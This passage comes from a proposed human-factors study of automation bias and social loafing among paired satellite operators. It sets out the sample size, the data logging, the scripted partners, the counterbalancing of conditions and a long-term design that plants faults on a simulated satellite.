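| Do the two effects make each other worse? | Whether the partner's effect is larger when there is an aid |
| Does accountability reduce loafing? | Whether it helps people in pairs more than people working alone |
| Is the second operator worth having? | Faults that both partners miss and faults that one operator misses alone |

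Forty operators could work in 20 pairs, with each pair doing every condition on a different day. If each four-hour session contained four faults that the aid did not report, the pairs would together face 80 such faults in each condition. That is about enough to distinguish a miss rate of 40% from one of 20%. These rates are plausible, since Skitka's students missed 41% of the faults that their aid did not report. The sessions should also include some wrong advice, to measure commission errors.

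This would take 32 hours of each operator's time, so one centre probably couldn't do it alone. The calculation is also rough, because it treats every fault as independent evidence when one careless operator may miss several. Comparing each operator's own results across conditions helps to offset this, and a small pilot study would show how many operators the full study needs. Testing whether automation bias and social loafing make each other worse would take about twice as many faults per condition, even if that interaction were as large as the effects themselves.

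The simulator should log every reading that each operator opens. Eye tracking could then help show whether someone who missed a fault had looked at the evidence. Partners should be free to talk, as they are at work, but each should press a silent button when they suspect a fault, before saying so, so that the researchers can score them separately. The researchers also need to score the other tasks, to find out whether operators who check less get more done elsewhere.

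With these records, the researchers could calculate each person's miss rate and the correlation between partners' misses. If people miss more faults in pairs than alone, a centre should look at accountability and workload. If each person does as well in a pair as alone but both partners miss the same faults, a separate source of data would help more.

One of Mitchell's experiments, which tested a database of past faults, paired each certified controller with a partner who was working for the researchers. A new study could add a similar partner, scripted to appear excellent in some sessions and unreliable in others. This would show whether professionals relax with a good colleague and work harder with a poor one.

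Operators who notice the aid failing will probably check it more afterwards, so different pairs should work through the conditions in different orders, and nobody should receive their results until the end. The researchers should also analyse the first session separately, since it is the only one in which the operators haven't yet seen this aid fail.

Even then, one silent fault an hour is far more than operators see at work. A longer study could add a simulated satellite to the real ones a centre monitors and plant one silent fault in it each week. Commands to that satellite would go only to the simulator, so a mistaken response could not damage a spacecraft. The extra satellite would take some of the operators' attention, and the centre would have to suspend the test whenever a real one needed help. Ten centres would collect 860 faults in about 20 months.
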